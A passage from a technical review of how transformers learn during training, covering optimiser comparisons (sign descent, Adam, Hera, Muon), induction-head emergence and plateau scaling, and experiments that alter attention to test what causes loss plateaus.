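Doubling σ₀ doubles the first three times, because larger random weights take more steps of fixed size to overcome. The fourth time doesn't change, because by then the responses have grown far beyond their starting values. Under gradient descent near a saddle, larger initial weights instead shorten the time to escape. σ₀ must also be small enough to keep the stages in order. If it is more than about 2.5 times the simulation's value and the other values stay the same, the third formula gives a later time than the fourth.

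Only the second time depends on the number of examples n. Signs already agree after about σ₀/(η√s) steps for any n. The second time includes an extra factor because votes can be close in the third stage, where a majority of one or two must outweigh the remaining random differences among n responses.

### What happened in the simulation

At the start, the query and key responses to noise had the same sign in 1,035 of 2,000 cases (100 rows times 20 examples), about what chance would give. By step 10, they had the same sign in 1,967. Of the 965 cases that started with opposite signs, 467 were now both positive and 471 both negative, so neither outcome was favoured.

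Step 10 is therefore when the signs agree, and it should be compared with σ₀/(η√s), which is 2.5 here, instead of the 50 in the table. Step 2,000 is the end of the run. The noise token's attention to the signal was already close to zero at about step 150, when the outvoted key responses began to turn. The outvoted query responses began to turn at about step 300.

Attention stayed near one half through the first three stages, and a rough calculation is consistent with this. More than half of the noise coordinates in this simulation occur in several noise tokens, which reduces the change in a noise response to about 12η per step. The noise token's score for itself is then about 0.2 at step 40, which leaves 45% of its attention on the signal, and about 3 at step 150, which leaves 5%.

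Those shared coordinates also put the simulation outside the theorem's conditions, which require s to be so small that noise tokens almost never overlap. The theorem also needs √s to be larger than n, or the second stage would end after the third, but in the simulation √s is 9 and n is 20. The sequence of events therefore seems robust, but the formulas for its timing remain largely untested. No experiment varied σ₀ or n and measured the stages.

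### The loss and attention

Under the theorem's conditions, the training loss is still of constant order when the fourth stage ends. It reaches a small value ε after at most 2·ln(1/ε)/(ησ_p·s) steps. The noise token's attention therefore sharpens while the loss is still high. The signal token's attention moves much later, by about 1/(η√(m_k·σ_p·s)) steps, when the loss can already be close to zero.

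The loss can fall before attention sharpens because uniform attention already passes the noise token to the output. The noise token's two attention weights, one from each query, add up to 1 at the start and at most 2, so sharpening can at most double its contribution. Its value response, however, can grow without limit. In a version with ten tokens, gradient descent with a step size of 1 reduced the training loss quickly while the query and key weights hardly changed.

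In the simulation, the two processes overlap. By the same rough calculation, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64 by step 40 and to about 0.47 by step 150. After that it falls exponentially, because each step adds a fixed amount to the outputs and the logistic loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. Gradient descent slows at this stage because its steps shrink with the loss.

### Why attention settles on noise

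The signal coordinate is the same in every example, so all n examples contribute to its gradient. A noise coordinate usually matters in only one or a few examples. In the simulation, the gradient for the signal coordinate is therefore about a hundred times as large as for a typical noise coordinate that occurs once. Gradient descent keeps this difference in its updates, and the value response to a noise token would at first grow about a fifth as fast as the response to the signal. Sign descent removes the difference by moving every coordinate by the same amount, including all 80 coordinates of the noise token.

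The noise token then has the more useful value on the training set, so attention shifts towards it. The memorised noise does not help on a new example, and the response to the signal is still small. Li and colleagues prove that the test loss stays above 0.1 no matter how small the training loss becomes.

The model can have a high test loss and still classify nearly all new examples correctly, though with low confidence. This happens when σ₀ is small enough that the model's weak response to the signal still outweighs its random response to unfamiliar noise. With a larger σ₀, its accuracy can drop to chance.

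The theorem alone does not show that sign descent is the cause. It assumes noise tokens with a length of at least order n², and at that strength gradient descent would also learn the noise faster than the signal. The evidence that sign descent does worse comes from experiments with weaker noise. On images of the digits 3 and 7 with noise added around the edges, all optimisers reached a training loss below 0.05, but gradient descent had a lower test loss than sign descent at every noise level. However, the researchers tuned gradient descent's step size separately for different noise levels.

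### How closely Adam follows sign descent

Adam went through nearly the same stages on the synthetic data, and its test loss on the noisy digits was also high. By step 600, attention had almost converged with Adam and with sign descent, but with gradient descent it was only beginning to move away from one half.

Sign descent approximates Adam's early phases better than its final ones. The late differences depend on β₂, which sets how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. With β₂ below 0.9, Adam's loss curve closely resembled that of sign descent. With values closer to 1, such as the common 0.999, the loss no longer fell exponentially, and the outvoted query responses never changed sign. Li and colleagues found that changing momentum, the averaging of the gradients themselves, made little difference, but a larger β₂ made Adam's steps for the query weights shrink earlier,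 before the gradients did. This happens because the running average still contains the larger squares of earlier gradients.

Extra layers also affect the end of training most. In a three-layer model with residual connections and feedforward blocks, signs agreed in 1,922 of 2,000 cases by step 10, but the final sign changes often stopped halfway because the computer rounded extremely small gradients to zero. Without residual connections, the later stages became irregular, and the signal token's attention to itself sometimes rose when the theory predicts it should fall.

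The comparison with gradient descent is harder to apply to real language models. Gradient descent fitted the training data in all these experiments, but it often fails to do so with large transformers, so its better test loss may not carry over to them.

### Preconditioning with the covariance of the tokens

Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that directions with weak gradients get larger steps. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett derive a preconditioner for softmax attention from the covariance of the tokens.

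The model performs linear regression using one or more attention layers, each with a value matrix U and a merged key-query matrix V. The tokens are the n training inputs, which are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The target for an input x is Φx plus noise, where Φ is a fixed matrix.

With many tokens, softmax attention becomes linear. Multiplying the Gaussian density of a token x′ by exp(xᵀVx′) shifts its mean to ΣVᵀx and leaves its shape unchanged, so the attended average for the query x is ΣVᵀx. A residual connection adds x itself, and one layer predicts x + UΣVᵀx. The loss above its minimum is then

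½‖UΣVᵀΣ^½ − X*‖², with X* = (Φ − I)Σ^½

where I is the identity matrix. This is a matrix factorisation problem, in which the product of two trained matrices has to match a target. The covariance Σ makes it uneven, because inputs that vary little in some direction produce small gradients there.

The researchers therefore change coordinates so that the covariance disappears and the loss becomes ½‖ŨṼᵀ − X*‖². Their algorithm, Hera, takes ordinary gradient steps in the new matrices Ũ and Ṽ. For a single layer, and apart from terms that rescale the two matrices, the equivalent steps in the original coordinates are proportional to

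−G_U·C⁻¹ for U and −C⁻¹·G_V·C⁻¹ for V

Here G_U and G_V are the gradients and C is the measured covariance of the tokens. In a direction with variance 0.01, the inverse multiplies the gradient for U by 100 and the gradient for V by up to 10,000. Unlike sign descent, this correction depends on the data and preserves relative differences in gradient size that have other causes.

The convergence theorem applies to a variant called Hera-PSD. It keeps the product ŨṼᵀ in every layer positive semidefinite, which means that the product never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees. With high probability, the loss above its minimum after t steps is at most

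‖X*‖²·exp(−ct) + K·d²·q/n

where d is the input dimension, q grows like ln n, and c and K are constants. All layers train together, and neither constant gets worse as the number of layers grows.

An exponential rate can still be slow. In the simplest case, with one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and X* = 1, the theorem's formulas give c ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁸, so the first term of the bound takes about 25 million steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a linear target, a fixed output layer, an added penalty that balances the matrices, and a symmetric, positive definite X*.

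Two further conditions limit how far the result applies to plateaus. Under the theorem's conditions, attention scores stay so small that the weights for any query differ by only a few per cent, so attention never sharpens and the value matrices compensate. The last layer also starts at a size tied to the smallest eigenvalue of X*, so training does not begin close to zero, and a fast start cannot be attributed to the preconditioner alone.

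The accompanying experiment dropped the penalty and used data that do not fit the linear model. Three-layer models predicted the next state of the chaotic Lorenz system from the previous five. After 4,096 updates, the average test error was 0.041 for Hera, 0.27 for Hera-PSD, 1.8 for Muon and 2.2 for AdamW. The researchers tried 44 settings for each method, but trained on only 500 examples from one trajectory. Hera had the lowest error but, unlike Hera-PSD, has no convergence guarantee.

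### Muon and attention heads

Muon rescales the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole before taking a step. A singular value decomposition splits this gradient into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to approximately 1. Sign descent instead equalises the magnitudes of the gradient's individual entries. The two rules coincide on a linear network with diagonal weight matrices if Muon uses the exact decomposition and no momentum.

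Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath analyse this idealised form, called spectral gradient descent, in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They apply it to the linear-attention model of Zhang and colleagues, in which gradient flow learns the heads one by one, each after a wait of about 1/(λ²v₀) for an input direction of variance λ and a starting size v₀. Under the spectral rule, the value, key and query of every head grow at the same constant rate until the head is finished. With very long prompts this takes a time of λ^(−1/3):

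| Variance λ | Gradient flow, v₀ = 0.01 | Spectral rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 625 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | 1,100 | 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 1.71 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.15 |

The columns use different units of time, so only ratios within a column are meaningful. The slowest head takes 16 times as long as the fastest under gradient flow and 1.6 times as long under the spectral rule. The starting size has no effect on the spectral times and almost none on those for sign descent.

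For these four variances, the loss under the spectral rule falls from 1 to 0.93 at time 0.5, 0.50 at time 1 and 0.12 at time 1.36. It has a short, slow start and no later plateaus.

The theorem assumes that each head starts aligned with its own direction. Small initial weights produce this alignment under gradient flow, but not under the spectral rule. In simulations without this assumption, the heads still learned together. With 20 heads and two directions to learn, gradient descent activated only as many heads as necessary, while the spectral rule activated all of them.

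### What the sequential order had provided

At time 1 in the spectral example, the model has learned 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the four directions. A model trained by gradient flow has a similar loss, 0.60, after its first drop, but it has learned one direction completely and has not learned the other three.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether learning one part at a time helps a model find rules shared by several tasks. They trained a two-layer softmax transformer with two heads per layer to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. The training data contained the skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the model predicted sequences with the unseen skip −2 almost as well as those with skip 2. When trained with Muon, it learned the training skips but did poorly on −2. The SGD-trained model relied more on one head, while the Muon-trained model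 used both about equally.

This advantage of SGD persisted with three or four heads and with a different held-out skip, but disappeared when the researchers added layer normalisation or feedforward blocks, or switched to the cross-entropy loss. Standard transformers use all three. Muon also failed with only one head per layer, so learning several heads at once cannot fully explain its failure.

Other runs do suggest that the order of learning matters. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen skip, but AdamW did better when the researchers switched on the heads one at a time and, within each head, the query and key rows one at a time. This result depended strongly on the step size. Introducing the skips gradually, with all weights active, did not help Muon.

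Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, which may not be the right one. In another experiment, the researchers trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and added a pixel whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the shape of the digit and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better on those images.

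## Induction heads: when a two-layer attention circuit appears

Most of the models discussed so far have a single attention layer, whose attention can sharpen only once the output layer has learned something. An induction head needs two attention layers, and neither is much use without the other. The circuit continues repeated patterns, so after A B … A it predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) credited these heads with most of the in-context learning in language models. Later work found that other heads matter more for learning from examples in a prompt. Induction heads form abruptly, and the training loss drops sharply at the same time.

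### One sequence, two layers

Take the sequence fox 4 owl 7 bat 2 owl. The next token should be 7, because 7 followed the earlier owl.

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position by layer 1 | Does the copy match the final "owl"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | – | – |
| 2 | 4 | fox | No |
| 3 | owl | 4 | No |
| 4 | 7 | owl | Yes, so layer 2 copies 7 |
| 5 | bat | 7 | No |
| 6 | 2 | bat | No |
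| 7 | owl | 2 | (this position makes the prediction) |

The first layer attends by position and copies each token into the next position. The second layer attends by content, comparing the final "owl" with these copies, finding the match at position 4 and passing on the token there, "7". A single layer of this kind cannot find the match because position 4 has no information about "owl" until the first layer adds it.

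Before training, attention is uniform, so the first layer adds an average of fox, 4, owl and 7 to the fourth position. The useful token makes up only a quarter of that average, and a tiny share in a long context, so the second layer has very little to match. As long as the second layer doesn't use the copies, changing where the first layer attends has no effect on the circuit's prediction, so the first layer's attention gets zero gradient through the circuit.

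### Early theory trained the layers in stages

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text from Shakespeare's character statistics, except that in each sequence a few trigger characters were always followed by characters chosen for that sequence. After those characters had appeared once, a two-layer transformer predicted them with over 99% accuracy, and a one-layer transformer with about 55%. To study the order of learning, the researchers froze the embeddings and most of the value and output matrices, and trained the key matrix of each attention layer, the second layer's output matrix and a feedforward layer.

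The model first learned which characters generally follow which. It then learned to predict from a uniform average of the context, and attention sharpened only after that. Bietti and colleagues call this order top-down, since learning starts near the output. Their theory reproduces it by training the output matrix, the second attention layer and the first attention layer in turn, with one gradient step each. Because the theory fixes this order in advance, only the experiments support it. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, found a similar sequence when a generic token sometimes replaced the correct one. The model learned to predict the generic token very early and formed the induction head more slowly.

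Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, explained how the first layer can learn which earlier position to attend to. In their task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, and the transition probabilities change from sequence to sequence. They proved that the gradient for attention between two positions measures the mutual information between their tokens, or how much one token reveals about the other. Information can only be lost along a chain of dependencies, so the gradient is largest between a token and the one it directly depends on. When every token depends on the one before it, the transformer learns an induction head.

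In that proof, the first attention layer is trained before the second. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024), by Chen, Sheen and colleagues, extends the analysis to tokens that depend on several predecessors. Here a feedforward network is trained first, then the first attention layer, then the second. These schedules differ but all work, so the proofs cannot show which order ordinary training follows.

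### From 28D² weights to three

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) removes the imposed stages. Each sequence contains N pairs, each an item followed by its label, and ends by repeating one of the items. The model has to return that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of dimension D. Each pair also gets a random positional vector, which is attached unchanged to the item and with its two halves swapped to the label, so a model can learn to link the two. The positional vectors change from sequence to sequence and do not reveal a pair's place in the sequence.

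The model has two softmax attention layers, each with one head, a merged key-query matrix and no value matrix. It appends each layer's output to the existing vector instead of adding it, which keeps the copied information separate from the original. An output layer turns the result into a prediction, and the loss is the squared error without the usual factor ½. The three weight matrices have 28D² entries in total.

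If all weights start at zero and training uses the population loss, just 19 numbers describe them throughout training. The proof uses the fact that rotating all items and labels together leaves the data distribution, and therefore the average gradient, unchanged. Only multiples of the identity are unchanged by every such rotation. A similar symmetry argument for the positional vectors also allows multiples of the half-swapping matrix. Each block of weights is therefore either zero or described by one or two numbers.

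In the experiments, just three of the 19 grew large:

- α controls how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- β controls how strongly the final item attends, in the second layer, to positions with a matching copy.
- γ controls how much of the attended tokens the output layer passes on.

These three are exactly the parts of an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. An ordinary attention-only transformer with separate query, key and value matrices also learned this structure, apart from some noise.

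### Why the wait grows like N²

Muşat and colleagues proved that in the three-number model, γ always reaches ½ first, then β, then α. γ takes time Θ(N), while β and α take Θ(N²), so the whole head takes Θ(N²) to form. The theorem assumes gradient flow, orthonormal input vectors and a final item that always comes from the last pair.

The output layer changes first, as in the regression task. Under uniform attention, the correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of the average, which gives γ a slope of about 1/N. But with 100 pairs, passing on this average lowers the loss by only about 0.5%.

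The theorem gives growth rates without constants, but under its assumptions a short calculation supplies them. Once γ is close to 1, and while attention is still nearly uniform,

dβ/dt = exp(α)/(2N²), dα/dt = β·exp(α)/(2N²)

The correct label gets about 1/(2N) of the second layer's attention, and the matching item makes up only about 1/(2N) of the copy at that label. Multiplying these two fractions gives the factor 1/N². The slope for α also contains β, so it is zero until the second layer has begun to use the copies.

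Apart from the constant, these are the equations for the regression plateau, with β in place of the output weight and α in place of the score gap. As before, α = β²/2, and the solution goes to infinity after a finite time, here about 2.5N². For 100 pairs, ignoring corrections of a few per cent, the calculation gives:

| Event | Training time | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches ½ | 0.69N | 69 |
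| β reaches ½ | 0.96N² | 9,600 |
| α reaches ½ | 1.7N² | 17,000 |
| Attention sharpens and the loss drops | 2.5N² | 25,000 |

Muşat and colleagues count the head as present once all three numbers exceed ½. At that point in their calculation, the last label still puts less than 1% of its first-layer attention on its own item, and the loss has hardly changed. The loss drops visibly later, though on the same N² timescale.

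Experiments to check the theorem recorded when each number emerged for different values of N, and the total time followed the predicted quadratic curve. This supports the exponent in the simplified model, but that model merges the key and query matrices, which leaves out a source of delay in standard transformers.

### Associative recall in a standard transformer

Zucchet and colleagues ran a closely related experiment on transformers with feedforward blocks and layer normalisation. Each sequence contained N_pairs key-value pairs and a final key, drawn from a vocabulary of N_tokens symbols. They defined the end of the plateau as the moment when accuracy reached 5%, and found

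plateau length = 0.55 · N_tokens^0.79 · N_pairs^2.25

with R² = 0.982. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the plateau by 1.7, while doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by 4.8. For 256 tokens, the formula gives about 22,000 steps with 16 pairs and 107,000 with 32.

Accuracy rose in a single jump, and both attention layers sharpened at the same time. This is compatible with the fixed order in the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, because β can grow for a long time without visibly changing attention. Its effect on the scores is multiplied by the matching item's share of the copy, and that share stays tiny until the first layer sharpens.

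Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent of N_pairs is so large because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns jointly, and each adds to the exponent. The N² law fits this idea well, since each layer contributes one factor of N. The measured exponents fit less well. In their regression task, a transformer trained with Adam had an exponent of 0.80 for context length, and two such contributions total only 1.6. This comparison is rough because the tasks and architectures differ, but part of the 2.25 remains unexplained. They suggest that the exponent of N_tokens is small because residual connections already largely pass tokens to the output, so a larger vocabulary adds little to what the model must learn.

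Repetition helped here too. Repeating the queried key within a sequence made the ability appear up to four times sooner, and using some keys more often across sequences made it appear up to twice as soon. But too much repetition within a sequence reinforces a shortcut, because when the queried key occurs several times with the same value, a model can often succeed by returning the most frequent value without matching anything.

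### Predicting the onset in language models

In language-model pretraining, longer contexts have the opposite effect on the number of steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text with different batch sizes B (sequences per update) and context sizes C. To detect induction heads, they showed each model a random sequence twice. During the second showing, they measured how much attention a head gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The onset is the point where this score begins to climb steeply. The number of updates before it is approximately

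U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The fit covers 35 models. Twenty-nine are GPT-2 models with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, and six are Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. The formula's predictions, converted into tokens, correlated with the observed onsets at r = 0.986. Each update processes B·C tokens, so the two ways of counting give different pictures:

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
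|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 million |

With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads start to form after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the context length, for example, reduces the number of updates by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%.

Model size had no detectable effect on the onset. Its coefficient in Aoyama and colleagues' regression was almost exactly zero (p = 0.97). A two-layer model with 50 million parameters is therefore enough to estimate the onset for a much larger one, at least within the tested range.

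The equation has no term for the step size, and all the GPT-2 runs used the same peak value, 0.0005. The step size rose gradually over the first 1% of each run. This warmup took more updates when batches or contexts were small, which may account for part of the delay in those runs. The exponents describe one training recipe and would have to be measured again for another.

A longer context helps here, although it delays the head in recall tasks. Aoyama and colleagues point to three effects of lengthening the context. It makes the match harder to find, as in the recall tasks, but it also puts more tokens into each update, and longer stretches of natural text contain more repeated word pairs. In the recall tasks, even a longer sequence provides only one prediction to learn from, whereas a language model learns from a prediction at every position.

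### How much repetition a head needs

Aoyama and colleagues separated these effects by selecting text with more or fewer repeated pairs while keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition made the head's score climb faster after the onset but did not significantly change the onset. No head formed at the lowest level of repetition, or with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

They then generated artificial text from natural word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that complete a pattern A B … A. Reliability is the probability that B comes next. Across 60 models, the boundary for forming a head was approximately

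reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

If 10% of tokens complete such a pattern, B has to follow about 37% of the time, rising to about 89% if only 1% do. Reliability matters more than frequency, probably because a head that copies B lowers the loss only when B is usually right.

When each token was statistically independent of the one before it, no head reached a high score, even if pairs repeated constantly. Other measures did show some copying. Near the boundary, word categories and a word-frequency distribution like that of natural language made a head more likely to form.

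An earlier onset also does not always lead to a lower final loss. With 1,024-token contexts and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, the onset always came after fewer updates when batches were larger, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes.

### Steady data behind a sudden change

A sudden change in a model could come from a sudden change in its data, for instance if a few decisive documents arrived just before the model changed. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data and data order are public. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a trained model would change if a training sample had slightly more weight. They estimated the effect on one attention head, through that head's own weights, rather than on the overall loss.

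Retraining confirmed the estimates. Deleting the most influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the data in the period around the transition, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. Many influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless repeated strings, which fits the role of repeated pairs in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments.

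Three further results speak against a sudden trigger in the data:

- Influential samples were spread evenly over training, with no cluster before the transition.
- The researchers replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later periods. These worked too, and clearly better than random replacements.
- When they ignored the gradients of a random 95% of samples during the transition, the heads' scores still rose substantially.

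Chen and colleagues conclude that the head builds up steadily, and that the abrupt change follows once the model has seen enough tokens. Influential samples make this change happen sooner because they carry more of the relevant signal. Models trained with samples deleted and models trained with samples duplicated eventually reached similar scores, so no small set of documents determines whether the head forms.

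The equations for α and β show how this can happen. Their data distribution never changes, yet attention stays flat for most of the wait and then sharpens quickly. The 95% result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a smaller random sample gives a noisier estimate of the same average gradient. Still, the experiments did not track any quantity inside the models that accumulates in this way. Their influence estimates also leave out indirect effects, such as when a sample helps the induction head by first improving the previous-token head that supplies it.

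### A transition in data is different from one in time

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many training sequences a model needs before copying becomes the best-supported solution. It covers only the first half of the circuit. A single attention layer receives L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V and must output, at each position, the token before it.

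Their theory is Bayesian. It starts with a prior that favours small weights, adds the evidence from P training sequences and calculates which attention pattern is most probable. For softmax attention, two patterns compete. Uniform attention needs no differences between scores, so it costs nothing under the prior. Copying fits the data better, but singling out one token among L requires a score gap of order ln L, and the prior penalises the square of this gap. The benefit of copying grows like P/L. The two balance when P is of order

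L · (ln L)²

The most probable pattern is nearly uniform below this threshold and copying above it. The change is a first-order phase transition, in which the best solution jumps from one pattern to the other without passing through the patterns in between. Linear attention instead learns uniform averaging first, when the number of sequences is of order V², and then shifts gradually towards copying at around L^1.5·V^0.5 sequences.

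Lavie and colleagues tested the theory by training separate models on different amounts of data, using Adam and a noisy form of gradient descent that samples from the Bayesian distribution. In their main example, the loss with softmax attention dropped abruptly when the training set reached about 300 sequences, as predicted. With linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck in worse solutions, and the comparison excludes those runs.

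The horizontal axis of these results is the size of the training set, and every point on it is a different model at the end of training. In the work of Muşat and colleagues, the axis is the time within one run:

| | Transition in training time | Transition in the amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Steps of a single run | Number of sequences P, with a new model for each P |
| Data | Unlimited | Limited to P sequences |
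| Before the transition | An induction head is already the best solution, but training has not reached it | Nearly uniform attention is the best solution |
| Threshold | Time of order N² for N pairs | P of order L·(ln L)² for context length L |
| What would help | More steps or a stronger gradient | More data or a weaker penalty on large weights |

Meeting one threshold does not remove the need to meet the other. Unlimited data removes the second threshold, but the N² wait remains. If there are too few sequences, the theory predicts that longer training will not produce a lasting copy pattern. In pretraining that uses each document once, every step brings new data, so the onset measured by Aoyama and colleagues could reflect both kinds of limit.

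The difference also matters for predicting new abilities. Lavie and colleagues argue that nobody could foresee a first-order transition from a model's observable behaviour. Their argument applies to a series of finished models trained on increasingly large datasets. Within a single run, γ and β grow long before the loss drops, and someone who knew which weights to measure could track their growth. For language models, the onset equation gives an estimate before training begins.

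## Experiments that change attention directly during the plateau

In many of the models covered so far, attention is nearly uniform during the plateau and sharpens as the loss drops. Slow learning in attention could cause the plateau, but some other slow change, for instance in the embeddings, could instead delay both the sharpening and the drop in loss. Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention is the cause by changing it during training and observing the effect on the loss.

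### The moving-window sum

In the main task, the input is a list of 16 random numbers between 1 and 16. The first output is a copy of the first number, and every later output is the sum of the number in that position and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). For a list that begins 5, 9, 14, 3, the outputs begin 5, 14, 6, 0, because 9 + 14 = 23 leaves a remainder of 6 and 14 + 3 = 17 leaves 0.

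The model has one attention head followed by a feedforward network (MLP). Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which has no softmax, because earlier work had attributed abrupt learning to the softmax. Attention weights can therefore be negative. They trained the model with Adam at a step size of 0.0001 and drew a fresh batch of 256 sequences at every step, so memorising a fixed training set can't explain the plateau.

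During the plateau, the model already gets the first output right, which only requires copying, but does poorly on the other 15. A model that guessed those 15 at random would have a loss of about 2.6. The loss can't fall below about 1.3 because the model also has to predict the random input numbers.

Gopalani and Hu measured attention progress as the share of total absolute attention weight on the correct positions. This share would be below 0.1 if all weights were equal. It rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the whole run, including an early rise between steps 50 and 150, before the loss dropped.

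Two other quantities changed even earlier. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of the outputs were the same as the next output, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. The hidden states, the model's internal vectors at each position, also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 for all outputs except the first (vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1). Both values were much lower at the start of training and fell again as attention progress rose.

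The hidden states entering the attention layer stayed distinct, while those leaving it became parallel and grew much longer. This may be because, without selective attention, every position receives a similar mixture of tokens, which outweighs the position's own content. Gopalani and Hu leave the cause open, but they show that repetition is easy to learn. When the task was to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

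### Strengthening, weakening and fixing attention

The interventions changed either the attention weights themselves or the parts of the model that had to learn from scratch:

| Intervention | Effect on the plateau | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the correct attention weights by 10 | Shorter | More attention to the right tokens speeds up learning |
| Multiply them by 0.5 or 0.2 | Longer | Less attention to the right tokens delays learning |
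| Fix attention at its final pattern | No significant plateau | The other parts learn quickly once attention is right |
| Fix the MLP at its final values | Plateau remains | A finished MLP does not remove the delay |
| Fix the embeddings at their final values | Plateau remains | Finished embeddings do not remove it either |

The multiplications applied to every output except the first. With a factor of 10 from the start of training, the cosine similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. When the researchers introduced the factor at step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity fell immediately, and the model then stopped repeating itself and solved the task. With factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the repetition and the parallel hidden states lasted much longer.

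Multiplying a weight by 10 also multiplies the gradient that reaches its score by 10, if the error stays the same. The benefit in these runs could therefore come from having more attention in the right place, from a stronger learning signal for attention, or from both. Either way, the change acts through attention.

Fixing the attention pattern is a cleaner test. Gopalani and Hu took the key and query matrices, the embeddings and the attention layer's normalisation from a trained model, froze them, and trained the rest from random values. The loss then fell without a significant plateau, and the cosine similarity peaked at only about 0.45. Also freezing the attention layer's value and output matrices lowered the peak to about 0.15 and made training slightly faster. In a separate run, trained embeddings did not remove the plateau, so the improvement must depend on the attention pattern.

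This is good evidence that slow attention causes the plateau in this task, but it does not explain why attention is slow. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved for their task that the output layer has to move before attention can make useful progress. The runs with a finished MLP do not necessarily contradict this, because the output layer in that proof also includes the value matrix. Gopalani and Hu describe no run that fixes the value matrix, the MLP and the final layer together and trains only the keys and queries. Such a run would show how much of the delay comes from waiting for a useful output layer.

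### Other tasks and a repeat with softmax

Gopalani and Hu found abrupt learning in six more tasks, usually after the model had solved an easier part:

| Task | What the model produces during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of a list, modulo 17 | The correct first output |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | The correct leading digit, which is 0 or 1 |
| Rearranging a list in a given order | The right numbers in the wrong order |
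| Counting how often each number occurs | Almost entirely repeated outputs |
| Reversing or copying a list | Repeated outputs, but the plateau is very short |

The running-total task helps to rule out the training data as the source of the repetition, because its correct outputs never contain the same number twice in a row. During the plateau, the model still produced only a few distinct numbers, and its hidden states reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

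On the moving-window sum, the plateau and the repetition also appeared with more layers or heads, with narrower and wider embeddings, with softmax attention and with SGD. The SGD run used a step size of 0.1 because smaller steps typically left the loss almost flat for much longer. Gopalani and Hu did not report the interventions for these variants.

Baherwani and colleagues later tried a similar intervention in transformers with softmax attention. They added a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions in every head, which shifts attention towards those positions from the first step. In their parity task, each output bit depends on a fixed subset of the 16 input bits. When the subset contained eight bits, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the model with the added constant solved the task in under 1,000.

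They also used the intervention to find out why longer contexts lengthen the plateau in their cellular automata, where the next value of each cell depends on that cell and its two neighbours. With rows of 512 cells, ordinary training was still on the plateau after 10,000 steps. When the intervention helped attention, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. In this task, longer contexts delay learning almost entirely because attention takes longer to learn.

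Both tasks use fixed positions, as the moving-window sum does. Baherwani and colleagues note that content-dependent patterns, such as induction heads, may behave differently.

### What language models add

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same early signs in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They had each checkpoint generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. For many questions, the output was a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, which has 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and about 0.43 at step 600.

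They did not change attention in any of these models, so the observations cannot establish that slow attention was responsible. A model that has learned only how common each token is would behave much the same. It makes nearly the same prediction at every position, and nearly parallel hidden states are enough for that. The one-layer model in *Focus and Dilution* goes through such a stage before its attention changes.

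Baherwani and colleagues changed attention in language models, though not during training. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts. For a given prompt, they found the first checkpoint that ranked the correct next token highest. They then ran the preceding checkpoint with attention weights copied from the later one, leaving its other weights unchanged.

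Giving the earlier model the later model's attention patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability. This worked for copying a string, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and choosing the right name in a sentence. The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use these patterns, as expected if the output side learns first.

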